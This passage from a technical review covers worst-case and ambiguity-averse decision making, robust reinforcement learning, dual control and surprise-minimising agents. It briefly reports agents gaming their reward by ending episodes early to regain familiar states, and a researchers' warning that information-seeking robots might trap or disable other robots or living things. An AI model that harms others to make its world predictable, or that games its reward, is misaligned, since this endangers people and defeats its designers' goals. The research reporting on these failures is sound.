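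Snow's result follows from how the net benefit of the last dollar spent depends on the chance of a fire. An averaging owner spends until the last dollar brings no net benefit on average. That dollar would be wasted if there were no chance of a fire, and with proportional reductions, its net benefit changes in a straight line as the chance rises. The net benefit is therefore positive when the chance is above average, and an averse owner gives that case the most weight.

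The disagreement is thus about how prevention works, not how people treat unknown odds. Either assumption can be right, depending on the preventive measure. A vaccine that stops half of all infections helps most where the disease is common. A cheap lock that stops only casual thieves may help least in the neighbourhood with the most burglaries.

### Paying before the danger arrives

People often take preventive measures long before the loss could happen. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of someone who exercises when young to avoid a heart attack in old age. In his model, the agent pays in one period and faces the danger in the next. The payment is then equally painful whatever the odds turn out to be, which removes the reason for an averse agent to spend less on measures like the new wiring.

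Suppose each warehouse owner pays for a measure this year out of \$100,000, saves nothing, and starts next year, when the fire may happen, with another \$100,000. The averaging owner would now pay \$4,940 for any of the measures that make a fire less likely. The worst-case owner would pay the same \$4,940 for the wiring, \$7,360 for the patrol and \$1,990 for the smoking ban. For sprinklers, the averaging owner would pay \$3,960 and the worst-case owner \$5,910.

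When the owner pays in advance, uncertainty aversion raises the price they will pay for a measure exactly when the measure improves the worst case more than the average. In the worst case, where the chance of a fire is 30%, the sprinklers raise expected utility by 0.3, compared with 0.2 on average. The wiring raises it by 0.25 in both cases. The patrol and the smoking ban also raise it by 0.25 on average, but in the worst case the patrol raises it by 0.375 and the ban by only 0.1.

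Berger proved similar results for agents with milder aversion, provided they meet a further condition he calls ambiguity prudence, which means that their aversion to ambiguity doesn't grow as their prospects improve. If this condition holds and effort reduces the ambiguity, an averse agent spends more on self-protection than a neutral one. If effort leaves the ambiguity unchanged, an agent whose aversion falls as its prospects improve still spends more, while one with constant aversion spends the same. Under the same condition, aversion also increases self-insurance against a bad outcome.

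Berger concludes that ambiguity aversion generally favours prevention, but he excludes cases where effort increases ambiguity because he considers them implausible. The cheap lock and the smoking ban are ordinary examples of such cases. When prevention fails in the worst conditions, paying for it early doesn't restore an ambiguity-averse agent's demand for it.

### When the intervention itself may fail

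So far the owner has been unsure about the danger but sure that the sprinklers work. Li and Peter (2018), in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, study agents who are unsure whether prevention works. These agents know the probabilities and have no aversion to ambiguity, so the model is close to Brainard's. Such doubt lowers what a risk-averse agent will pay for self-insurance, because the protection itself becomes risky. It doesn't change what the agent will pay for self-protection if the average reduction in the probability of loss stays the same.

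An agent that can choose how much to invest may still respond to doubt by investing more, as a margin of safety. In one of Li and Peter's examples, uncertainty about the size of the remaining loss raises the best level of self-insurance from 7.19 to 7.83. Whether investment rises depends partly on whether the extra spending helps most when the loss is large. An agent can therefore value a measure less yet use more of it, so spending alone doesn't show how much the agent values the protection.

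Doubt about the intervention matters much more under worst-case planning. Suppose the sprinklers could save either nothing or \$22,000, which keeps the average at \$11,000, and the owner must pay in the year of the possible fire. An averaging owner who considers the two results equally likely would pay up to \$3,190, down from \$3,480. A worst-case owner who doesn't know those odds would pay nothing, because the worst case now includes both a 30% chance of a fire and sprinklers that save nothing.

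Aversion to uncertainty raises the price the worst-case owner will pay for reliable sprinklers to \$4,890, but it makes unreliable ones worth nothing to that owner, much as it ruled out untried control in the five-option example. If the two possible savings are equally far above and below \$11,000, the worst-case owner pays more than the averaging owner only when the lower one is at least about \$7,700.

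## Algorithms that are pessimistic while they collect their own data

A warehouse owner who won't pay for sprinklers that might fail could test a few to find out whether they work. Algorithms that collect their own data can likewise resolve their uncertainty by trying unfamiliar actions. But pessimism can stop an agent from ever trying those actions and learning what they do.

### How a pessimist gets stuck

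In the clinic example, the standard treatment scored 0.55 after the penalty for scarce data, and an experimental treatment that had cured three of four patients scored 0.25. Suppose the program now treats new patients and adds the results to its records, and that the experimental treatment really cures 75% of patients. The program gives the next patient the standard treatment because it has the higher score. After 10,000 more patients, the standard treatment scores about 0.59, while the experimental one still has four patients and a score of 0.25. With 50 more patients and the same cure rate, the experimental treatment would score 0.61. The program can now collect that data, but it never does because the standard treatment's score stays higher.

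A program that simply compares averages can get stuck too. It drops the experimental treatment if two or fewer of the first four patients recover, which has a 26% chance of happening. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a series of agents who each see the results so far and pick whichever of two options currently looks better, and it proves that all but a few of them may end up choosing the worse option. The pessimistic program has a more serious problem, because it avoids the experimental treatment whatever happens to the first four patients.

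An optimistic program adds the penalty to the average as a bonus, which gives the experimental treatment a score of 1.25 and the standard treatment 0.65. It therefore tries the experimental treatment, and the bonus shrinks with each new patient. If the experimental treatment cured only half of its patients, the program would typically return to the standard one after about 50 more patients, having lost about five recoveries. If it cures 75%, the clinic gains 15 recoveries per 100 patients from then on.

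The same trap occurs in actor-critic learning, a common way to train simulated robots. A critic network estimates how valuable each action is, and an actor network learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Many of these algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate to guard against overestimates, so an action valued at 10 and 6 counts as 6. The actor can then settle on an action that the low estimate wrongly favours and collect too little data elsewhere to correct the error, which *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls "pessimistic underexploration".

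To remedy this, *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) trains two policies. One still learns from the low estimate, while the other collects the data and follows a high estimate, which is the critics' average plus a multiple of their disagreement. The paper reports that this algorithm learns from less data than the standard method it builds on.

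### Planning for the worst while exploring optimistically

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning use a similar division of labour. Their agent practises in one world, usually a simulator, but they judge its policy by the worst world within some distance of that one. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, gave the first algorithm of this type with a proof that it learns efficiently. At step $h$ of each episode, it values action $a$ in state $s$ at

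$$\bar Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}(\hat P)}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\bar V_{h+1}\big]+b_h(s,a)$$

and takes the action with the highest value. Here $\hat P$ is the agent's estimate of the training world, $\mathcal{U}(\hat P)$ is the set of worlds near that estimate, and $b_h$ is a bonus that shrinks as the agent takes the action more often.

As in double pessimism, taking the minimum protects against differences between the training world and the real one. But the algorithm now adds a bonus, instead of a penalty, for what the agent doesn't yet know about the training world, because the agent can reduce that uncertainty with practice. The max-min objective includes the minimum but not the bonus, which the designer has to add. Without the bonus, the agent would have no reason to try an action that looked slightly worse.

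### States that the training world never shows

Lu and colleagues also proved that some problems of this type are impossible for any learner to solve. One example is a task with three steps and two states, where the agent earns 1 for each step in the good state and nothing in the bad state. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

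Suppose the real world may differ from the training world by shifting up to 10% of the probability from one next state to another after any action. In the worst such world, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one 10% of the time, and its chance of returning falls to 80% with the better action and 40% with the other. An agent that knows the better action can guarantee 2.79, while one that picks the other gets 2.75. An agent trained in the simulator can do no better than choose between them by tossing a coin, which loses 0.02 per episode compared with knowing the better action, and this loss doesn't shrink with more episodes.

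A bonus doesn't help, because no action in the training world leads to the bad state. In general, if the real world may move a share $\rho$ of the probability, every learner's total loss over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at least of order $\rho HK$ on some problem. If the bad state is reachable but very rare in training, the agent may still need an exponential number of episodes to learn about it. A fixed dataset that covers the bad state solves this problem, so an offline learner with the right data can beat an agent that collects its own.

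Lu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the worst state is worth nothing. For example, a robot that has fallen down the stairs may earn no reward whatever it does next. In the worst case, the agent reaches that state as often as possible, but it loses nothing by not knowing how to act there. The assumption fails in the two-state example because the agent can recover from the bad state if it picks the right action. It therefore suits tasks where failure is final better than tasks where a skilled agent could recover.

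The difficulty also depends on how the distance between worlds is measured. Under total variation, the measure in the example, something that never happens in training can have a 10% chance of happening in the real world. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, point out that other measures avoid this. In a set based on the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence, an event can happen in the real world only if it can happen in training, and the rarer it is in training, the less its probability can rise. With a radius of 0.05, an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance in training can have at most about a 1 in 430 chance in the real world. States that the agent has hardly seen therefore have little effect on its worst case.

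The table gives upper bounds on the regret, which is the total shortfall over $K$ episodes compared with the best worst-case policy. The bounds for the last two sets come from the conference version of the paper, *ORVIT*. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, $\rho$ or $\sigma$ is the radius of the set, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

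| Uncertainty set | Bound on regret | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,H^2SAK}$ | Worst state is worth nothing |
| Chi-squared | $\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$ | None |
| Kullback–Leibler | $\sqrt{H^4e^{2H^2}SAK/(p_{\min}\sigma^2)}$ | $p_{\min}$ has a known lower limit |

All three bounds grow with the square root of $K$, the number of episodes, so the bound on average loss per episode halves when $K$ quadruples. Under total variation, a larger radius lowers the bound because the worst-case world can end the rewards sooner, so mistakes about later steps matter less. Ghosh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the chi-squared bound by more than logarithmic factors.

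The bound for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, is much weaker. For a task of five steps, it includes a factor of about 72 billion. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this reflects the real difficulty of the problem, but their lower bound contains no exponential factor, so it remains open whether the problem is that hard.

Researchers have since extended these methods to problems with too many states to list. The regret bound in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) has one term for the difficulty of exploring and another for the error in estimating the worst case. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) studies several agents learning together and gives a bound with similar terms. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with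 Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a two-player version of the example to show that the unseen-state problem persists with more than one agent.

### Learning about an action without taking it

An agent can also do without a bonus if it learns about the actions it avoids from its ordinary experience. In *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, Sun, Qi and Shen consider an agent that has several complete models of its world, called prototypes, and knows that one of them is right. A hospital planning its breast cancer screening might have one model from its own records, another from a national institute and a third from an international study.

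In each episode, the algorithm drops any prototype that fits the data too poorly, then follows the policy with the best worst case over the remaining prototypes. Data can therefore shrink this uncertainty set, whereas the radius in Lu and colleagues' problem never changes.

This works under the assumption that a prototype that is nearly right about one action at one stage of the task is nearly right about every other action at that stage. So a prototype that is badly wrong about an action the agent avoids must also be noticeably wrong about the action the agent takes. In the clinic, suppose the only theory on which the experimental treatment fails also predicts that the standard treatment cures 40% of patients. If the standard treatment keeps curing 60%, the program can reject that theory without giving anyone the experimental treatment.

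With this assumption, regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Sun and colleagues proved the same guarantee for a program that plans as if the prototype closest to the data were correct. They compared the two programs on a grid of 20 squares, where the agent collected rewards on its way to the opposite corner but sometimes moved in the wrong direction. When the prototypes fitted the assumption, the worst-case planner collected more reward in the early episodes. Both programs had the same prototypes, so this gain probably comes from worst-case planning.

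The advantage was smaller when the researchers generated the prototypes at random, which meant the assumption might not hold. With ten prototypes, the worst-case planner beat UCBVI, a standard optimistic learner that did not use the prototypes, for the first 400 episodes. After 2,000 episodes, UCBVI was slightly ahead.

### Telling an adversary from bad luck

Planning for the worst everywhere can be wasteful if only part of the world is hostile. *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) studies a world in which some actions have fixed outcome probabilities that the agent can learn, while an adversary can change the probabilities of others at every visit. The agent knows how far the adversary could change them, but not which actions the adversary controls.

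The paper first shows how an optimistic learner can fail. One action earns a steady 0.18 per step, while two others each earn 0.25 if the adversary behaves well and 0.01 if it doesn't. The learner tries both risky actions for a while and earns 0.25 from each. It then continues with one, and the adversary cuts that action's reward to 0.01.

By the end of an equally long bad spell, the learner still values this action at 0.19, although the action has earned only 0.13 on average. The learner overestimates it because it estimates the value of each state separately. In the bad spell, the action leads to a state that earned 0.25 when the other risky action led there, and that earlier record inflates the estimate. The learner therefore keeps choosing the bad action. Over the whole period it earns 0.17 per step, less than the steady action would have earned.

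Lim and colleagues therefore added a check. Their algorithm starts by treating every action as random and exploring optimistically. After each step, it compares the value of the state it reached with the value it had predicted. If an action's total shortfall becomes too large to be explained by chance, the algorithm marks the action as adversarial and plans for its worst case from then on. The check may miss an adversary that does no damage, but the agent doesn't need protection from one.

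The algorithm's regret is measured against an agent that plans for the worst and knows from the start which actions the adversary controls. The regret bound has the same form as for a purely random world. In the example, the algorithm earned more than the best worst-case policy because it collected extra reward while the adversary behaved well. A planner that treated every action as adversarial did poorly. The algorithm is optimistic about what it hasn't tried and becomes pessimistic only after losses, so it wouldn't suit a task in which one bad outcome is unacceptable.

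### When worst-case planning leads to exploration

Control engineers have studied since the 1960s how a controller can steer a system and learn about it at the same time, a problem they call dual control. Umenberger, Ferizbegovic and colleagues (2019), in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, designed a controller that plans for the worst and explores without a bonus. It acts on a system that follows

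$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state (such as the position and speed of a motor), $u_t$ is the controller's input (such as a voltage) and $w_t$ is random noise. Costs rise with the squares of the state and the input, so the controller tries to keep the state near zero without using too much power. It doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$, but its data give an estimate of them and a region around that estimate that contains the true values with 95% probability.

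The input has two parts, a response to the current state and a random excitation whose only purpose is to produce informative data. The controller divides its time into periods, or epochs, and chooses a policy $\pi_i$ for each so as to minimise

$$\sum_i T_i\ \max_{(A,B)\in\Theta_i} J(\pi_i;A,B)$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of epoch $i$, $J$ is the average cost per step, and $\Theta_i$ is the region the controller expects to have when the epoch begins. Excitation in early epochs raises their cost but shrinks the later regions, so the uncertainty sets are decision-dependent.

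The formula contains no reward for learning, and Umenberger and colleagues stress that reducing uncertainty has no value in itself. If the controller plans for a single epoch with a fixed region, its best choice is not to excite the system at all. If it plans further ahead, it excites the system in the directions where uncertainty adds most to the worst-case cost of later epochs, and it ignores unknowns that matter little for control.

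The simulations in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning* used a system with three state variables and two inputs that would run out of control if left alone. Each trial began with data from 500 short experiments of six steps each, and then lasted 1,000 steps, divided into ten epochs. Over 100 trials, the researchers compared three controllers, all of which planned for the worst:

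- The look-ahead controller allowed for the effect of its excitation on the next ten epochs.
- The non-exploring controller planned one epoch at a time and used no excitation.
- The untargeted controller also planned one epoch at a time, but added excitation until its worst-case cost for that epoch matched the look-ahead controller's.

The look-ahead controller had the lowest total cost, although the non-exploring controller often had lower costs in the first few epochs. The untargeted controller reduced its overall uncertainty the most but still had higher costs than the look-ahead controller, which suggests that what a controller learned mattered more than how much it learned.

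A second test connected a real servo motor to a simulated system. After half a second of initial data, each controller ran for 2.5 seconds, divided into five epochs. The look-ahead controller did considerably better than the untargeted one. The test had only five trials. It also left out the non-exploring controller, so it supports the claim that targeted exploration works better than untargeted exploration, but not that exploring works better than not exploring.

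Neither test included a controller that averaged over the plausible systems and also looked ahead. Such a controller would also have a reason to explore. The experiments therefore show that an agent can plan for the worst and still explore, but not that planning for the worst makes it explore more.

### Why the forecast matters

The look-ahead controller seems to contradict the earlier result that a max-min agent often gives information no value. It values information because, to keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that its estimates of $A$ and $B$ will stay the same while the uncertainty region around them shrinks. This amounts to assuming that new data will rule out the worst systems.

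Suppose 1,000 patients are waiting at the clinic, and the program could give the first 100 the experimental treatment. The worst-case recovery rate is 0.55 for the standard treatment and 0.25 for the experimental one. The program can guarantee 550 recoveries by giving everyone the standard treatment.

| How the program judges the trial | First 100 patients | Other 900 patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
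| Expects the average to stay at 0.75 | 25 | 587 | 612 |
| Allows for a true rate of 0.25 throughout | 25 | 495 | 520 |

The forecasting program is pessimistic about every patient it treats but optimistic about what the trial will reveal. It predicts that the penalty will fall from 0.50 to about 0.10 after the trial, which would give the experimental treatment a score of 0.65, so it runs the trial. A strict max-min program is pessimistic about both. It judges the trial by the case in which the experimental treatment cures only 25% of patients. In that case the program would return to the standard treatment after the trial, with 30 fewer recoveries than if it had never tried the experimental one, so it doesn't run the trial.

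The time left also matters. With 100 patients waiting instead of 1,000, even the forecasting program would calculate that no trial of any length is worthwhile.

A strict max-min controller might still explore in some linear systems. The cost of control is not linear in $A$ and $B$, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't rule this out. But in these experiments the controller relied on the forecast to explore, and the designers chose that forecast.

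### Later work on robust dual control

Later researchers tried to make the forecast more reliable. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) explains that earlier methods approximated the uncertainty left after exploration because an exact calculation was too hard. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024) points out that methods with heuristic bounds of this kind don't guarantee that exploration will make the estimates as accurate as planned. It provides such a guarantee even when the disturbances are not random. *Beyond Asymptotics* (2025) proposes a strategy with guarantees for a limited number of samples.

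Other designs changed the role of pessimism. The controller in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) minimises the cost for the most likely system and uses the worst case only as a safety requirement to keep every plausible system stable. It explores to reduce the uncertainty that prevents it from using the best controller for the most likely system. The controller in *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (2020) first explores at the lowest worst-case cost, then switches to a robust policy based on the new data.

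Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, observe that most dual controllers explore because their designers add a weighted exploration term to the objective. This approach doesn't check whether exploring is worthwhile. Their system, which they tested on a simulated quadrotor, explores only when it can verify in advance that doing so is safe and improves the plan.

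*Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) studies a controller that knows how a system moves by itself but not how the controller's single input affects it. The controller must keep the total cost below a fixed multiple of the total size of the disturbances, whichever plausible model is true. If the system settles down quickly enough by itself, the controller can do this without acting. Otherwise, the control law may require at least a certain amount of input, and it includes a separate case for exploration. Onatski and Stock's central bank had a similar reason to act when the economy was unstable.

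### An infra-Bayesian learner

The infra-Bayesian rule averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst within each. It was almost entirely theoretical until Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working learner that uses it. They tested the learner on simple choices between two slot-machine arms in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

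In one test, the first arm paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. These probabilities could change at every pull, perhaps because an adversary chose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept doing so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because past results don't help predict the next pull.

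The pessimistic agent chose the second arm, so its regret could be at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulled the first. But the researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the test provides little evidence about the benefit of worst-case reasoning.

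A more informative test included a hidden trap. One arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better and worst-case reasoning for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table used probabilities for both and always chose the arm with the highest expected payoff.

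| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well in the risky worlds. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so this regret corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave a reward more often and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

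The agents in this test shared the same beliefs about the arms and differed in how they treated the chance of a trap. In the safe worlds, ambiguity aversion kept the agent from trying the better arm and so from learning that it was harmless. A learner could find this out without risk only if someone else, such as a mentor, tried the arm first.

The researchers also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent made the best choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

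The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and single choices that don't affect later ones, so the agent can't plan several steps ahead to gather information, make its surroundings more regular or take control of them. Its regret also grows linearly with the number of choices, whereas the average loss of the online robust learners shrinks with experience.

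## Simulated agents rewarded for predictable surroundings

Most of the learners in the previous section could change what they knew about the world but had little power to change the world itself. In another line of research, agents can rearrange their surroundings and earn rewards for avoiding surprises. The best-known example is *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". Living things keep some order around themselves despite weather, decay and rivals, and *SMiRL* tests whether a program would learn useful behaviour if keeping order were its only goal.

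### A reward for familiar states

At every step, the agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the next state:

$$r(s_t)=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the new state and $\theta_{t-1}$ are the model's parameters just before the agent saw it. In Tetris, the parameters are the share of time each square of the board has been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty adds −0.11 to the reward, while finding it full adds −2.3. An agent that maximises its total reward keeps down the entropy of the states it visits, which measures how widely they vary.

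An action changes both the state and the model used to score later states. The agent can therefore learn to accept unfamiliar states now to reach familiar ones later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter to escape changing weather.

They did not simulate the shelter, but invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose a robot has spent 20 days outdoors, with five days of each of four kinds of weather. Its model counts the days spent in each state, including the new state "indoors", and adds one to every count. The first day indoors then has a probability of 1 in 25, which is 4.6 bits of surprise, compared with 2.1 for another day outdoors. Each day indoors makes the next one less surprising. If the robot has 10 days left, moving in brings a total of 27 bits of surprise and staying out brings 21, so it stays out. If it has 100 days left,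 the totals are 84 and about 204, so it moves in.

### Disliking variation even when the odds are known

Suppose the delivery robot's reward depended on how predictable the bridge is rather than on how long its trips take. Once its model had settled, a bridge that was up 20% of the time would earn it an average of −0.50 per trip. A bridge that was always up would earn it zero, the best possible score, even though every trip by the canal road would then take 50 minutes instead of an average of 26. The model also doesn't account for the order of events, so a bridge that is up on every second trip scores as badly as one that is up at random half the time.

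Unlike a max-min agent, this one has a single model and no worst case. The two agents can make opposite choices. An agent might draw many balls from one of Ellsberg's urns, replacing each ball before the next draw. The known urn, which is evenly split, gives an average surprise of 0.69, the highest possible with two colours. If the unknown urn is 70% red, its average is 0.61. In the long run, a surprise-minimising agent does at least as well with the unknown urn, which most people avoid.

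A surprise-minimising agent dislikes variation even when it knows the odds, so it is closer to a risk-averse agent than to an ambiguity-averse one. A surprise-minimising robot wants a regular bridge only because it is regular, which is not in itself a reason for a robot averse only to ambiguity. Experiments with surprise-minimising agents can show when a preference for regularity leads to standardising, but not whether ambiguity aversion produces that preference.

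### What the agents learned to do

Berseth and colleagues chose games and robot simulations in which things keep happening even if the agent does nothing useful. The agents got no points for playing well.

In a version of Tetris with a 4-by-10 board and three-square pieces, new pieces fill the board unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, an agent rewarded for predictable surroundings cleared rows so reliably that it stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly not to lose. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, agents with the same reward learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty got worse at the games as they trained, and simulated robots with that reward jumped off the cliff.

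Only some of this behaviour standardises the environment. Clearing rows keeps the board much the same from one moment to the next, but dodging fireballs leaves the player's surroundings unchanged. The nearest test of the shelter idea was a haunted house where enemies chased the agent but could not enter a safe room, whose doors moved between episodes. The trained agent put up with more surprise while it searched for the doors and had much less afterwards. But it found the room only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, and the rest of the house remained as disorderly as before.

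### The dark room

An agent that wants only familiar states could find a dull corner and stay there. Critics raise this objection, known as the dark room problem, against predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that a silent, empty room should then be ideal, yet people can hardly bear to stay in one for long. Hunger doesn't solve the problem, because someone in the room can predict getting hungrier.

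One reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Thornton, Friston and Clark make this argument in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation. An animal that evolved amid light and movement expects them, so a dark room surprises it and it leaves. Animals that evolved in caves stay. The conversation also includes the objection that the theory can explain any behaviour if a theorist may assume whatever expectations fit. Sun and Firestone compare such explanations to saying that people dance because they predict they won't stay still.

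Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that the expectations lean towards good outcomes. A creature predicts that it will be well fed, then eats to make the prediction true. Sun and Firestone object in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the creature wants, so the theory brings back the desires it was meant to replace. They also note that people who expect to drink too much may ask friends to stop them, whereas the theory implies that they should drink to make their prediction true.

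Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that leaving the room leads to more errors now, but what the creature learns outside helps it make fewer in the long run. The invented robot moved into its shelter for a similar reason, but it gained by making a new state familiar rather than by learning how the world works. Sun and Firestone answer that the reply doesn't specify how long the long run is, and that people reread favourite poems even when they have little left to learn from them.

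SMiRL illustrates the reply about expectations. Its model usually starts each episode empty, so the agent doesn't expect anything better than a dark room. In one experiment, though, Berseth and colleagues pre-filled the model's history with a Tetris board in a chosen pattern, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble that pattern. These expectations changed the agent's behaviour, but the researchers had to supply them, which amounts to giving the agent a goal.

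Without such a goal, the agents looked for something like a dark room. In Doom, they learned to end each episode as soon as possible because that returned them to a familiar opening scene, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents stacked pieces in a single tower to lose quickly. They stopped when the researchers made the episode continue after a loss, with the old boards still in the model's history. The agents learned to keep order partly because the researchers had blocked easier ways to avoid surprise.

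### What happens if the agent does nothing

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put the same kind of agent, rewarded for minimising surprise, in two simple worlds. In a maze where nothing moves, it stood still. In a large field of butterflies flying at random, it standardised its surroundings by catching the butterflies, because each catch left one fewer moving object. An agent rewarded for surprise explored the maze until it found the exit and kept away from the butterflies.

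Berseth and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of instability by comparing the entropy of the states seen by three agents: one acting at random, one seeking novelty and one minimising surprise. The table shows how much the entropy for each of the other two agents differed from that of the random agent in some of their games. A negative sum of the two differences means the game is disorderly when left alone, so there is more room to reduce entropy than to increase it.

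| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, taking cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The measure fits the idea that instability matters, but it can't predict much by itself, because you can only calculate it after training the surprise-minimising agent and seeing how much order it creates.

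Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that decides before each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. Afterwards it compares the entropy $H$ of the states it saw with the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ that a random agent would produce:

$$f=\left|\frac{H-H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

The agent tries both avoiding and seeking surprise, and increasingly favours the one with the higher score. If avoiding surprise lowers the entropy by 5% and seeking surprise raises it by 40%, the agent will mostly seek surprise.

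This agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris. In the large field, it caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small field, where even a random agent catches most of them, it could make as much difference by avoiding the butterflies, and it ended up avoiding them. The score measures how much the agent raises or lowers the amount of disorder, so an agent can learn to control its surroundings without making them more regular.

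### When the agent sees only part of the world

Hiding is easier for an agent that sees only what is nearby, since anything out of sight can't surprise it. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a world with an empty room and a room of moving particles. The agent could see a few squares around it and could permanently freeze any particle in view. It often hid in the empty room when given SMiRL's reward for familiar observations, but when rewarded for information about where the particles were, it found them and watched them move.

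The researchers' own reward led the agent to find the particles and freeze them. It depends on what the agent believes about the whole world, including the parts out of view. Let $q_t$ be the agent's current belief, in the form of probabilities for each hidden state $z$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The reward is

$$r_t=\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log \bar q(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log q_t(z)\big]$$

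The first term is high when the current belief resembles earlier ones. A loose particle keeps moving after the agent looks away, so the agent's belief about it keeps changing. Once the agent has frozen the particle, it knows where the particle is without looking. The second term rewards the agent for current uncertainty and is meant to encourage exploration. The reward as a whole therefore does not simply penalize uncertainty.

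Learning and control depend on each other in this world. The agent must find a particle before it can freeze it, and once the particle is frozen, the agent no longer needs to watch it. But the agent has no reason to search for particles that its model doesn't contain, so a second policy collected data in places where the model predicted badly. The robust learners in the previous section similarly needed an added bonus to explore.

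The same reward led agents to shoot monsters in a Doom arena and to freeze a bouncing box in a three-dimensional room. A variant with an extra reward for information tended to pin the box against a wall but let it keep bouncing, perhaps because the movement still provided some information. The researchers trained each agent three times. Their own variants differed only in the reward, so the comparison is good evidence that the reward determines whether an agent watches moving things or stops them.

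Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots with this reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because a disabled robot is easier to predict. An agent without safeguards might also trap or destroy living things, unless it calculated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

### Separating noise from ignorance

SMiRL treats a surprise in the same way whether it comes from chance or from something the agent could learn. A more recent design separates the two. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, start from the objective

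$$I(\theta;S')-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(S'\mid\theta)\big]$$

where $S'$ is the next state and $\theta$ now stands for the unknown facts about how the world works. The first term is how much the agent expects the next state to teach it about those facts. The second is the randomness that would remain if it knew them all, weighted by $\lambda$.

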